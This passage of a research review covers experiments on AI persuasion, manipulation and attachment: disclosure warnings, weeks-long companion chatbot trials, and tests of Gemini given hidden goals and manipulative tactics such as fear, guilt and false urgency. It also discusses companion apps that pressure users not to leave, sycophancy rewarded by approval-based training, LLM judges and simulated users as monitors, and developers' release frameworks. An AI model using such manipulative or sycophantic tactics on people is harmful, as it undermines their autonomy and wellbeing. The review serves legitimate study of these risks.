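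Other experiments test the question more directly by changing what people believe about their conversation partner. In a 2025 paper in *PNAS Nexus*, cited by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, Boissin and colleagues found that dialogue was about equally persuasive whether people thought their partner was an AI or a human. Cheng and colleagues told participants that a reply came from either a person or an AI, although an AI had written all the replies. People trusted the replies labelled as human more, but approval in a reply affected their judgement about equally whichever label it had.

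Jones and colleagues found that people followed AI advisors more often than human ones, 83% of the time compared with 65%. The human advisors were real people who wrote their own messages, so the difference may come from what the advisors wrote. The result therefore does not show that believing a partner is an AI makes people more willing to follow it.

Disclosing the chatbot's instructions had a much larger effect than the AI label. The average shift fell to 6.3 points, about half the shift in the other groups. These participants also rated the conversation as more manipulative and wanted stronger penalties for the campaign behind it. They wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no label, so they hadn't simply stopped listening. However, revealing a secret instruction also hints at the study's purpose, and some participants may have changed their ratings less in order to appear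 independent.

A real manipulator is unlikely to publish its instructions, but a general warning does not need the cooperation of the chatbot's operator. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, September 2026) reports two experiments with such a warning. The warning told people that developers or users can instruct language models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present one side of an issue. Across 3,208 Americans, warnings reduced attitude change by an estimated 48% (interval 37% to 59%). In the second experiment, also telling people which position the chatbot would argue for made no detectable difference. The warnings did not detectably reduce people's trust in AI generally.

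The estimate of one-half is less secure than its interval suggests. The average change without a warning was 8.4 points, and warnings reduced it by an average of 2.1 points, only about a quarter. The two calculations weight topics differently, so they need not agree. However, the chatbot usually argued against the participant's first answer, so part of the 8.4 points will be regression to the mean. Removing that part would make the reduction a larger share of the true effect. Orchinik and Rand have good evidence that a warning reduces the effect, but much weaker evidence of the size of the reduction. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

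The warning in *Just the Facts* made little difference to belief in conspiracy theories, though the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The effect of a warning may also depend on the subject. People who learn that a chatbot is arguing one side of a housing dispute have a reason to discount what it says, because there is probably a good case on the other side, but they have less reason to discount a specific fact that contradicts a conspiracy theory.

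Warnings have worked less well against influence that doesn't look like an argument. In the experiment with sponsored books, an advance warning and "Sponsored" labels together reduced how often people chose those books by 5.7 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. The group sizes imply an interval from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 1, so the combination may have helped somewhat. This condition also ran about two weeks after the unlabelled one, which makes such a small difference harder to interpret. The labels identified the sponsored books but did not show that the chatbot was playing down the others. In the autocomplete experiments, Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that warning people about the assistant's bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce its influence. Cheng and colleagues suggest teaching users to recognise sycophancy, but did not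 test whether this would make them less sure that they were in the right.

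## Trials lasting weeks: engagement, attachment and reliance

Attachment, habit and reliance take longer than one conversation to develop, so researchers study them by giving people the same chatbot day after day and taking repeated measurements.

A user's first impression of a chatbot can be too favourable or too harsh. A chatbot that jokes and asks personal questions may be charming at first and tiresome by the third week, while a dry one may come to seem dependable. A chatbot with a memory also changes as it stores what the user tells it. Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026) argue in *The User-In-Context Framework* that by the 500th interaction people are responding to a different chatbot from the one they knew at the 10th, and that their own behaviour helped to change it. Developers can also update a model without telling anyone, so a long trial of a commercial product may test more than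 one chatbot.

In these trials, researchers vary the chatbot's tone, whether it speaks or writes, what people discuss with it, or how much it behaves like a friend. They measure loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence (needing the chatbot to feel all right) and reliance on its advice. They also record how much people use the chatbot, which participants largely decide for themselves.

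### Voice, topic and time spent

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran with 981 people. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined three ways of using ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or on any subject the person chose). Participants had to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day. They exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it, or about 11 per person per day.

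The revised paper reports no significant effects of voice or topic. Fabes and colleagues still describe the trial as evidence that both influence emotional dependence, the conclusion of an earlier version.

The better-known result is that people who spent longer with the chatbot were lonelier, socialised less, and reported more emotional dependence and more problematic use. Guingrich and Graziano (2025) point out in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* that these associations were small. They are also not randomised findings, because participants chose how long to use the chatbot beyond a five-minute minimum.

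Heavy use could therefore be a cause of loneliness or a symptom of it. Suppose a man's partner leaves him in the second week of the trial, and he starts talking to ChatGPT for an hour every night. In the data he looks the same as someone who sees his friends less because he uses the chatbot. Adjusting for how lonely he was at the start doesn't distinguish the two, because he wasn't lonely then.

Loneliness also fell slightly across the whole sample during the four weeks. Every group used the chatbot, so this could have happened without it.

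### A companion compared with word games

Guingrich and Graziano did include a group that used no chatbot. They randomly assigned 183 American adults to chat with Replika, a companion app, or to play word games such as Wordle, for at least 10 minutes a day over 21 days. Participants earned bonuses for taking part regularly, and both groups did so about 6.6 days a week. The analysis covers the 155 who finished.

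The groups did not differ detectably in loneliness, social health or how participants thought the activity had affected their relationships. With about 78 people in each group, the margin of error for a difference between groups is about 0.3 standard deviations, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit or harm.

The groups did differ on one measure. After one and two weeks, the Replika group reported a stronger desire for company, support and someone to talk to (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale after the first week). By day 21 the difference was no longer detectable. Guingrich and Graziano interpret this as a desire to connect with other people. But participants reported only whether they wanted company "right now", so someone who felt more sociable and someone who felt more alone could give the same answers.

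People who attributed more human qualities to Replika also reported a larger and generally more positive effect on their relationships. Guingrich and Graziano propose that wanting connection leads people to see the chatbot as human, and that seeing it as human makes it affect their social lives. They did not randomise how human the chatbot seemed, though, so they can't establish that order. Seeing Replika as human was also unrelated to scores on the separate social health scale, so it may have affected what people thought the chatbot was doing for them more than how their social lives were going.

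Four weeks after the trial, 65 people from each group said whether they had carried on with the word game or Replika. In the word-game group 62% had, compared with 22% in the Replika group. Among people who had not sought it out, Replika was clearly less habit-forming than a popular daily puzzle. But six of the 65 people in the Replika group were still using it, and a trial of this size can't show whether a few people in a hundred become seriously attached.

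### Chatbots that behave like friends

The largest trial, from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, is reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers varied how much a chatbot behaved as if it wanted a relationship. In the study, a relationship-seeking chatbot jokes, simulates emotion, claims to have had personal experiences, reveals more about itself over time and shows interest in the user, while a relationship-avoiding one is cold and formal.

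They could have written different instructions for each version, but users can talk a chatbot out of its instructions. Instead they used a steering vector, a set of numbers that represents the behaviour inside the model. While the model is producing a reply, they change its internal activations:

new activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual. Positive values make it more relationship-seeking and negative values less so, which lets researchers set a dose, much as in a drug trial. The team made five versions of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, with λ ranging from −1 to 1.

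They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version of the chatbot for four weeks, with a 5- to 10-minute conversation every weekday. They also randomised whether people talked about personal matters or British policy, and whether the chatbot could draw on earlier conversations. About 89% of participants finished. The table compares all the relationship-seeking versions with all relationship-avoiding ones.

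| Outcome, on a 0 to 100 scale | Average difference | Course over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | Difference fell from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2, not detectable | Stable |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose in both groups, faster with relationship-seeking versions |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 | Fell in both groups, faster with relationship-seeking versions |
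| Reliance on the chatbot | +2.7 | No clear separate trend |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 | Measured before and after |
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend, not a tool | +14.5 | Stable after the first week |

Kirk and colleagues interpret these results using a distinction from addiction research between liking, the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting, the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, but a smoker may crave cigarettes they no longer enjoy. In the trial, the appeal of the relationship-seeking versions faded while sadness at the end of conversations grew.

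The first part of that pattern is well supported, although slightly more than half of the narrowing happened because people warmed to the cold versions. The evidence for growing attachment is weaker. Sadness increased mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose their daily conversations, and some may have been sorry that the study was ending. That could explain a rise in every group, but not why people with the relationship-seeking versions were sadder on average.

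Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether each person's liking and wanting rose or fell. In 23% of them, wanting grew while liking fell, which the team treats as a sign of dependency. Individual trends over a few weeks are noisy, so this sorting will put some people in that category by chance. The difference between randomised groups is more informative. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more showed the pattern. When they also discussed personal matters, it was one more for every 11.

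Appeal, attachment and the wish for future companionship peaked at a moderate level of friendliness, around λ = 0.5, and were lower at the maximum. Giving the chatbot access to earlier conversations made little difference to most outcomes, although participants clearly noticed it. This is some evidence against the idea that a chatbot's growing memory of the user drives attachment, at least within a month.

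The relationship-seeking versions slightly improved people's mood immediately after a conversation, but over the month they had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. The estimated effect on emotional health was zero, with an interval of 0.05 standard deviations either side. This is good evidence that the chatbot's manner did not matter much to the wellbeing of the average person who used it for 10 minutes a day. The result doesn't show how people would have fared without a chatbot.

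A parallel trial comes closer to that comparison. In it, 1,506 other people had one conversation and answered questions a month later. People in the month-long trial had about twice the odds of choosing to say goodbye to the chatbot at the end, which took a little time, as people in the one-conversation trial. Those who had talked about politics all month had slightly better emotional health than people who had talked to the chatbot once, but those who had talked about their feelings did not. The researchers did not randomly assign people to one trial or the other, so the differences may not come from the extra conversations.

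### What long use means

Time spent with a product doesn't reliably show that people value it, though companies often treat it as a sign that they do. In these trials, time is especially hard to interpret because the researchers paid participants to spend it. Outside a trial, someone may talk to a chatbot for an hour because it is helping them through a divorce, because they open it whenever they are bored, or because it makes leaving awkward.

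*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examines how popular companion apps reply when users say goodbye. In its preliminary study, a substantial share of users sent a farewell message before leaving a chatbot, especially when they were more engaged. A farewell gives the app an opportunity to keep the user from leaving. The apps' owners have a financial reason to prolong conversations, because the apps make money from subscriptions, purchases and advertising. The researchers hypothesised that the apps often use emotionally manipulative language at this point, and they included Flourish, an app they expected not to do so, as a contrast.

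Researchers can classify how chatbot apps respond to a goodbye without a long trial, by sending each app a goodbye and reading the reply. To find out whether the replies keep people talking, they have to randomly vary which reply users receive. Even then, a longer conversation would not show that the user enjoyed it, because a usage log records how long someone stayed but not whether they spent that time enjoying the conversation or apologising for leaving.

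Other measurements can help show whether people keep using a chatbot because they value it, out of habit, or because they feel pressure to. Kirk and colleagues asked separately how engaging and how helpful the chatbot was, and the relationship-seeking versions scored higher on engagement but not on helpfulness. Researchers can also ask people whether they stayed longer than they meant to, what they would otherwise have been doing, and whether they would give up something to continue.

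The same ambiguity affects how developers train chatbots. They commonly train models on people's ratings of short, isolated conversations, so the models learn to produce whatever people approve of at the time. Cheng and colleagues found that participants in short experiments rated sycophantic replies more highly. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the relationship-seeking versions' advantage in ratings was nearly three times as large in the first session as in the twentieth. A developer who relied on early ratings would overestimate how much people want a chatbot that acts like a friend.

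Kirk and colleagues suggest that training chatbots on user approval may explain why they have become so sociable. They used a language model to score 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and found that relationship-seeking behaviour rose by about 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model corresponded to λ = 0.28, not far below the dose with the strongest effects. The trend fits their explanation, but developers may also have made their models friendlier on purpose. The team did not train a chatbot on user approval to see whether it became more relationship-seeking.

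### Encouraging and limiting use

Researchers can find out whether heavy use causes loneliness without controlling every minute of it. They can randomly encourage some people to use a chatbot more, for example with daily reminders, and leave the rest alone. Because the groups are random, any later difference in loneliness must come from the encouragement or from chance. If the encouragement works only by increasing use, then

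effect of one extra daily minute = difference in loneliness ÷ difference in daily minutes.

Suppose the encouraged group averages 20 minutes a day and the other group 8, and the encouraged group ends up 1.2 points lonelier. Each extra minute a day then adds about 0.1 points of loneliness, at least among people whose use the reminders changed.

Chandra and colleagues (2025) ran a five-week trial close to this design, which Guingrich and Graziano summarise. They encouraged 89 people to use a chatbot for at least 10 minutes a day and told another 60 to use AI and the internet as usual. The encouraged group became more attached to the chatbot but not measurably more dependent on it. However, the researchers also told that group to discuss emotional subjects, such as struggles in their lives or relationships. This changed what people talked about as well as how much they talked, so dividing the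 difference in attachment by the extra minutes of use would give the wrong estimate of the effect per minute.

*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) surveyed 114 of the 149 participants again a year later. The two groups did not differ significantly in dependence, problematic use, social connection or loneliness after correction for multiple comparisons. Before that correction, the encouraged group was significantly lonelier. With 69 people in one group and 45 in the other, the survey could easily have missed differences of up to about 0.4 standard deviations. The encouragement lasted only five weeks, so the follow-up measures its after-effects and can't show what a year of heavier use would do.

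Limiting use would be a more direct test for people who already use chatbots heavily, but none of the trials described here did this. Researchers could recruit people who spend two hours a day with a companion app and randomly cap half of them at 20 minutes. If the capped group became less lonely than the other, heavy use was probably part of the cause. If the cap made no difference, heavy use was more likely a symptom of loneliness, unless people had moved to another app. Some participants might lose support they depended on, so the researchers would have to watch them closely and let them leave the trial.

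### What dependence scales measure

Researchers usually measure dependence with questionnaires adapted from research on addiction. Respondents to the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, for example, report whether they are preoccupied with the chatbot, find their use hard to control, lose sleep over it or hide it from others. Such questionnaires are meant to identify people whose use interferes with the rest of their lives, regardless of how many hours they spend on it.

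Suh and colleagues used an adapted version in their one-year follow-up. The average score was 1.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and only seven of the 114 people scored above the midpoint. The researchers left out two questions, about anxiety when the chatbot is unavailable and failed attempts to cut down, because they overlapped with another questionnaire in the survey. Both are among the clearest signs of addiction, so the scores may miss some of what the original version was designed to detect.

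People who had used AI at all for company or escape a year earlier scored about half a point higher on problematic use than those who had not. At the follow-up, problematic use correlated more strongly with using AI to manage feelings or overcome difficulties (0.69) than with how often people used it (0.44).

The stronger correlation may come partly from overlap in the wording of the questions. One sign of problematic use on the scale is turning to the chatbot to relieve helplessness or anxiety, which is much the same as using it to manage feelings. Participants also answered both sets of questions in the same survey, so emotional use may be a cause of problematic use, a result of it or another description of it. The prediction from a year earlier only partly solves the timing problem, because nobody measured problematic use at that point and people who were already struggling might have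 given the same reasons.

The follow-up also lost some of the people most likely to have problems. The 35 who did not take part were younger and more impulsive, and 74% of them had reported a mental-health condition, compared with 47% of those who took part. The low scores may therefore understate how common problematic use was in the original group.

People who say they are dependent on AI can also score low on questionnaires meant to measure dependence. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least once a week. The 74 who agreed that they were dependent on AI disagreed, on average, with the items on existing dependence scales. Their median answer to a statement about being emotionally dependent was the lowest possible, the same as among the other participants.

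Their written accounts suggest that this is because the scales measure distress, craving and absorption, whereas these people mostly meant that they had handed over work they used to do themselves. They described turning to a chatbot before thinking about a problem, using it to get through a maths class, or feeling unable to make a decision without it. Some thought their own skills were fading. Only five of the 74 used chatbots for reasons related to companionship.

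This doesn't make either measure the correct one. A student may call herself dependent on a chatbot in the sense that people depend on their cars, without having lost control over her use. Someone else may score low on an addiction scale but no longer be able to write an essay unaided. Finding out whether a skill has declined requires testing the person without the chatbot, as Rani and colleagues did with fake news.

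Milton and colleagues also found that people who called themselves dependent typically used chatbots several times a day, while the others used them several times a week. The groups did not clearly differ in session length, so a warning shown after an hour of continuous use could miss someone who consults a chatbot 40 times a day for a minute at a time.

### Beliefs after weeks of use

Kirk and colleagues also report effects on beliefs about AI itself. After a month, people who had used relationship-seeking versions rated AI 11 points higher on how conscious it seems, and 4.9 points higher on whether it really is conscious and has feelings. Most participants still thought that AI is not conscious. In the parallel trial with a single conversation, the difference in belief about real consciousness was 0.9 points, which could not be distinguished from zero.

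The relationship-seeking versions of the chatbot expressed emotions and claimed to have had experiences, although nobody had told the chatbot to argue that AI is conscious. People who hear this every weekday may come to take some of it literally. In the one-year follow-up by Suh and colleagues, general attitudes towards AI did not differ detectably between people who had been encouraged to use it and people who had not.

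None of these trials seems to have tested whether weeks of use make people easier to persuade on other topics. A trial could test this by having participants use one chatbot for a month, then presenting half of them with an argument for a policy from that chatbot and the other half with the same argument from an unfamiliar one. A larger change of opinion in the first group would be evidence that attachment makes an argument more persuasive.

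## Tests of manipulative tactics, simulated users and developers' release decisions

Trials that last for weeks are too slow to repeat for every new model, and developers have to decide whether to release a model before the public has used it. They therefore also test a model's propensity, which is how often it uses manipulative tactics. These tests need few or no human participants, but measuring efficacy, which is how much people change after talking to the model, still requires them.

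### Scoring a model's conduct

The simplest tests send every model the same fixed prompts and score the replies. Akbulut and colleagues describe several. DarkBench tests for manipulative design patterns, including flattery and tactics for keeping users in the conversation. Fixed prompts cost little to run and make models easy to compare, but a single reply can't show what a model does when the user hesitates or objects.

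*CogManip* (2026) tested 13 models as assistants in 13,000 four-turn conversations with a simulated user. The simulated user had a written profile and a situation to react to, and it asked follow-up questions, raised doubts or showed emotion. Each tested model wrote out its reasoning as well as its reply, but the simulated user saw only the reply.

Most teams can't have people read 13,000 conversations, so researchers usually give most of the scoring to another language model, called a judge. In *CogManip*, judges rated dialogues from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulation strategies. Fourteen trained people used the same scales to rate 1,680 dialogues from only six of the models.

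A model that is slightly manipulative in every conversation can have the same average score on these tests as one that is highly manipulative in a tenth of them and harmless in the rest, though the second is probably more dangerous.

### Google DeepMind's nine studies

Akbulut and colleagues measured propensity and efficacy in the same experiments. They ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India), with 10,101 people in total.

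In the policy studies, participants considered a proposal such as letting police use live facial recognition in public. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary sum ($1,000 in the American version) between a steady fund and a risky one. In the health studies, they chose between two supplements, one more effective and the other with fewer known side effects. Everyone gave a first answer on a scale from 0 to 100, received one-sided information, and answered again.

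The researchers randomly assigned about a third of participants to each of three conditions. One group turned over flip cards that favoured one option. A second group talked to Gemini for at least five exchanges, while Gemini followed a hidden instruction to promote one option without deceiving the participant or inventing misinformation. For the third group, Gemini had a hidden goal and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics.

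Participants could then act on their final view. They could sign a petition or donate part of a bonus to a campaign group; ask to see a financial adviser or invest a bonus; and ask to see a health adviser or exchange a bonus for a trial of the supplement. Participants learned at the end that the campaign groups, funds and supplements did not exist.

The researchers counted a belief as strengthened if someone who began neutral or on the promoted side moved at least half the remaining distance to that end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. Someone who began on the opposite side counted as changing sides if they crossed the midpoint. The percentages below come from the study's raw counts.

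| Outcome | Flip cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI also told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: belief strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
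| Finance: invested bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: belief strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

In policy and finance, the AI clearly changed more beliefs than the cards did. Its effect on actions was weaker, and only two of the six actions, signing the petition and investing the bonus, became detectably more common. Some of the increase in signing follows automatically from the change in beliefs, because participants saw only a petition that matched their final view, and the researchers counted only signatures on the promoted side.

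On health, the AI with only a hidden goal strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did. Participants found this chatbot repetitive and rated its knowledge at 2.8 out of 5, compared with 4.3 for the equivalent chatbot in the policy studies. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's safety training on health may have made it stick closely to the information in its instructions, making the conversation dull.

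### How the baseline changes an odds ratio

Akbulut and colleagues report their main results as odds ratios, which depend heavily on what the comparison group did. Suppose 100 people talk to an AI, 100 read one-sided cards and 100 get no information at all:

| Group | Changed sides | Did not | Odds of changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 60 | 40 | 60 ÷ 40 = 1.50 |
| One-sided cards | 40 | 60 | 40 ÷ 60 = 0.67 |
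| No information | 20 | 80 | 20 ÷ 80 = 0.25 |

Compared with the cards, the AI has an odds ratio of 1.50 ÷ 0.67 = 2.25. People who talked to it were 1.5 times as likely to change sides (60% against 40%), so it would be wrong to read 2.25 as "more than twice as likely". The uncertainty is easiest to calculate on a logarithmic scale, where the standard error comes from the four counts:

√(1/60 + 1/40 + 1/40 + 1/60) = 0.29.

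Going 1.96 standard errors either side of ln 2.25 and converting back gives a 95% interval from about 1.3 to 4.0.

Compared with no information, the odds ratio for the same 60 people is 1.50 ÷ 0.25 = 6. If the cards had also changed 60 people's minds, the odds ratio compared with the cards would have been 1.

Something similar happened in the real data. When told to manipulate, the AI strengthened the beliefs of 49% of eligible people in finance and 59% in health. The cards strengthened the beliefs of only 17% in finance but 58% in health, so the AI's odds ratio was 4.76 in finance and 1.04 in health. The researchers presented the finance cards as analysts' opinions and the health cards as reviews from a focus group, and they think people may have found the reviews more appealing.

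Akbulut and colleagues conclude that AI manipulation was highly effective in finance and least effective in health. The results show only that the AI's advantage over a particular set of cards was largest in finance. Every group received information, so the studies can't show how much either the cards or the AI changed what people would otherwise have believed or done. The comparison also doesn't isolate any one difference between a conversation and six cards, such as the chance to ask what a fund's returns mean.

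Participants in India differed detectably from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. They were more likely to take the promoted actions in policy and health, for example, although fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. But the researchers pooled the conditions for these comparisons, and the policies were different in each country. The results show that people in India responded differently to the whole procedure, which is a good reason to test there, but they don't show whether the AI's advantage over the cards was different there.

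### More tactics, similar results

The researchers counted eight tactics, only in the policy studies, where they had checked the judge's accuracy: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, maligning a group of outsiders, pressure to conform, false promises, false urgency, encouraging people to doubt their own perception, and encouraging them to doubt the sources around them. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of Gemini's replies when it was instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% when it was given only a hidden goal.

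These are shares of replies, so the share of people who encountered a tactic was higher. If tactics occurred independently in each reply, 84% of five-reply conversations would contain at least one tactic at the first rate, and 37% at the second.

Using manipulative tactics more than three times as often made little difference to the results. The instructions to manipulate had a detectable effect in three of the 12 comparisons in the table, none of them in policy. A modest effect in the policy studies is still possible, because the difference between the two AI conditions in the share of people who changed sides could plausibly be anything from about 3 percentage points in favour of the gentler prompt to about 9 in favour of the manipulative one.

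Participants hardly noticed the tactics, either. On average, they rated the policy chatbot 3.5 out of 5 for being balanced and objective when it was instructed to manipulate, and 3.7 when it was not.

Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in beliefs and behaviour, while maligning outsiders and sowing doubt about other sources were associated with more change in beliefs. Gemini may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting, so the results don't show that guilt trips backfire. The researchers also tested many combinations of tactic and outcome without correcting for the number of tests, and they revised these results after finding an error in how they had filtered the data.

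Akbulut and colleagues had hoped that developers might be able to estimate a model's influence before release just by counting the manipulative tactics it uses. The results give little support to that idea. The count is still useful to anyone who thinks, as the researchers do, that frightening or shaming people is wrong whether or not it works.

### Whether the judge was right

All these counts depend on the judge, a language model given definitions and a few examples. The researchers first tested it on clear cases that two to five outside experts had labelled. Its labels matched the experts' 94.8% of the time. Of the replies it flagged, 92.8% contained the tactic, and it caught 93.8% of the replies that did.

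The judge did much worse on a harder set of replies that an earlier version of it had flagged, agreeing with human raters only 57.3% of the time. This set contained no obviously innocent replies, so the figure understates the judge's accuracy in ordinary conversations.

The human raters were not a reliable standard. On a small sample of hard cases, the researchers compared experts' labels with those of the judge and of lay people, using a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Experts' agreement was 0.15 with the judge and −0.05 with lay people. Akbulut and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge has a more stable grasp of manipulation than lay people have. But 0.15 is very low, and the more natural conclusion is that people disagree, as philosophers do, about where manipulation begins.

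The gap between 30.3% and 8.8% is too large for the judge's errors to explain, since the same judge scored both conditions. The individual figures are less certain. In simulated conversations where Gemini had no persuasive goal, the judge flagged 1.9% of replies. False alarms therefore probably account for only a minority of the 8.8%, unless the judge misreads persuasive replies more often than neutral ones.

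### Standing in for people

Simulated users do not get tired or upset, and researchers can expose them to conduct that no ethics board would allow with people. For this reason, Akbulut and colleagues used simulated participants with high or low expertise and high or low resistance to persuasion. The model used manipulative tactics in 64.5% of its replies when instructed to manipulate and in 22.3% when given only a hidden goal. Both rates were more than twice those with real people.

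The researchers think simulated and real participants probably behaved differently in conversation. They also note that they could prompt the model more aggressively when no real people would be exposed to it, so the use of simulated users may not explain the whole gap. The simulation still ranked the conditions correctly, and fear, guilt and maligning outsiders were the most common tactics with both kinds of participant.

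Measuring efficacy with simulated users would also require them to change their minds for the same reasons people do. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) tests this with online discussions in which the person who posted an opinion confirmed whether a reply had changed it. Models and people agreed on the strongest cues. On subtler cues, people responded more to new content and assertive language, while models gave more weight to formatting and to how closely a reply stuck to the topic. Models also responded too little to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility.

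This is a serious flaw in a test of manipulation, which is meant to detect appeals to fear and guilt, among other tactics. A simulated user might dismiss a frightening message that would persuade a person, and be persuaded by credentials that a person would ignore. Every model also became harder to persuade when instructed to judge the exchange as an outside observer instead of playing the person who had posted the opinion, so researchers could get a different result by changing only the instructions.

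*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) uses two kinds of listener. The first was a bot that responded rationally to information. In the second experiment, people took the bot's place, because they might yield to appeals to emotion or authority regardless of how well the persuader understood them. This made the experiment less controlled but the reactions more natural. The participants were still playing a part, with preferences that the researchers had assigned, so the experiment did not test their own convictions.

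*Ψ-Bench* (2026) provides some evidence in favour of simulation. The same persuader debated with people and with simulated users built from those people's profiles, and its scores were comparable. However, a model judge produced the scores from the transcripts, and a conversation can look equally persuasive in a transcript whether the listener has changed their mind or is just being polite. The same caution applies to the good score of the more elaborate simulation by Moore and colleagues.

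*PRISM-X* (2026) describes two comparisons of simulated and real users that would show where a simulation goes wrong, which comparing them on a whole conversation doesn't. In the first, the simulated user reads a real person's conversations with four models and ranks the models on that person's behalf. In the second, it holds its own conversations with the models before ranking them. If it does well on the first task and badly on the second, the problem is probably how it talks. If it does badly on both, it is also a poor judge of what people like. The design tests preferences between models, but it would work equally well for persuasion.

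The most direct test of prediction comes from the experiment on hidden aims in everyday advice. Shen and colleagues gave four models the transcripts and each person's first rating, and asked them to predict the second. The correlation between predicted and actual change ranged from 0.38 to 0.46, so the predictions accounted for at most about 21% of the variation in how people changed.

The models' errors were large. People's changes had a standard deviation of about 22 points, so predicting no change for everybody would have given a typical error of about 22. GPT-4o, the best of the four models, had a typical error of 20. Llama 3.1 70B had one of about 22, so by this measure it did no better than predicting no change. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama overestimated the average change of 3.3 points, Llama by almost double. It was mainly GPT-4o that underestimated how far people shifted, though Shen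 and colleagues write in their summary that models do so systematically. Telling the models about each person's background and personality did not consistently help.

Simulated users are therefore good enough for checking whether a model will manipulate when told to, and for comparing versions of a model before testing the most manipulative ones on people. The evidence does not justify using simulated users to estimate how many people a model would influence.

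### OpenAI's removal of persuasion

Persuasion was one of four risks that OpenAI tracked under the first version of its Preparedness Framework, the policy that links test results to safeguards and release decisions. The others were cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. OpenAI graded each on a scale from low to critical.

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a tracked risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. Biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement met these criteria. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its Model Spec (its published rules for how models should behave), limits on using its products for political campaigning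 or lobbying, and investigations into misuse such as covert influence operations.

A system that reaches the "High" level in a tracked category must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before OpenAI deploys it, and an internal safety group reviews those safeguards. Persuasion no longer has such a level, so a bad result on a persuasion test would not trigger this process.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, calls the removal of persuasion the one big change he is "definitely not okay with". He objects that OpenAI did not even make it a research category, which the company's *Preparedness Framework* uses for possible severe risks that do not yet meet the criteria for tracking. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators instead of a core risk.

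OpenAI's announcement did not explain which criterion persuasion had failed. The requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable is a more likely reason than measurability, which researchers' experiments have largely established. Influence on opinion usually builds up slowly and, in the longest follow-up, most of it faded. But a vote or a transfer of savings can't be taken back when the opinion behind it fades. A risk can also matter without resembling a biological weapon, which is an argument for handling it under other rules, provided that the results of tests under those rules have consequences.

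### Google DeepMind's threshold

Google moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework as a "critical capability level", a threshold beyond which a model without extra safeguards could pose a risk of severe harm. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the original definition, which concerned the misuse of models to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in particular high-stakes settings. In March 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) still described the threshold as exploratory.

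The April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* describes the risk of manipulation as strong manipulative capabilities being "misused in ways that could reasonably result in large scale harm". Google says it included this risk because early research identified manipulation as one of the areas where future models are most likely to pose significant or severe risks.

Google runs "early warning evaluations" before a new frontier model's first external release, and sets an alert threshold that the model is meant to cross before it reaches the critical level. If a model crosses the threshold, staff and outside experts assess how close it is to the critical level, and Google draws up a response. This usually means more safeguards, but Google can also raise the alert threshold if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level and that the risk is acceptable.

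Google can still release a model that reaches the critical level if it considers the remaining risk acceptable. One factor is whether equally capable models with few safeguards are already public, since Google reasons that its own release would then add little risk. This is sensible for any single release, but if every developer reasoned this way, the least careful one would set the standard for all of them.

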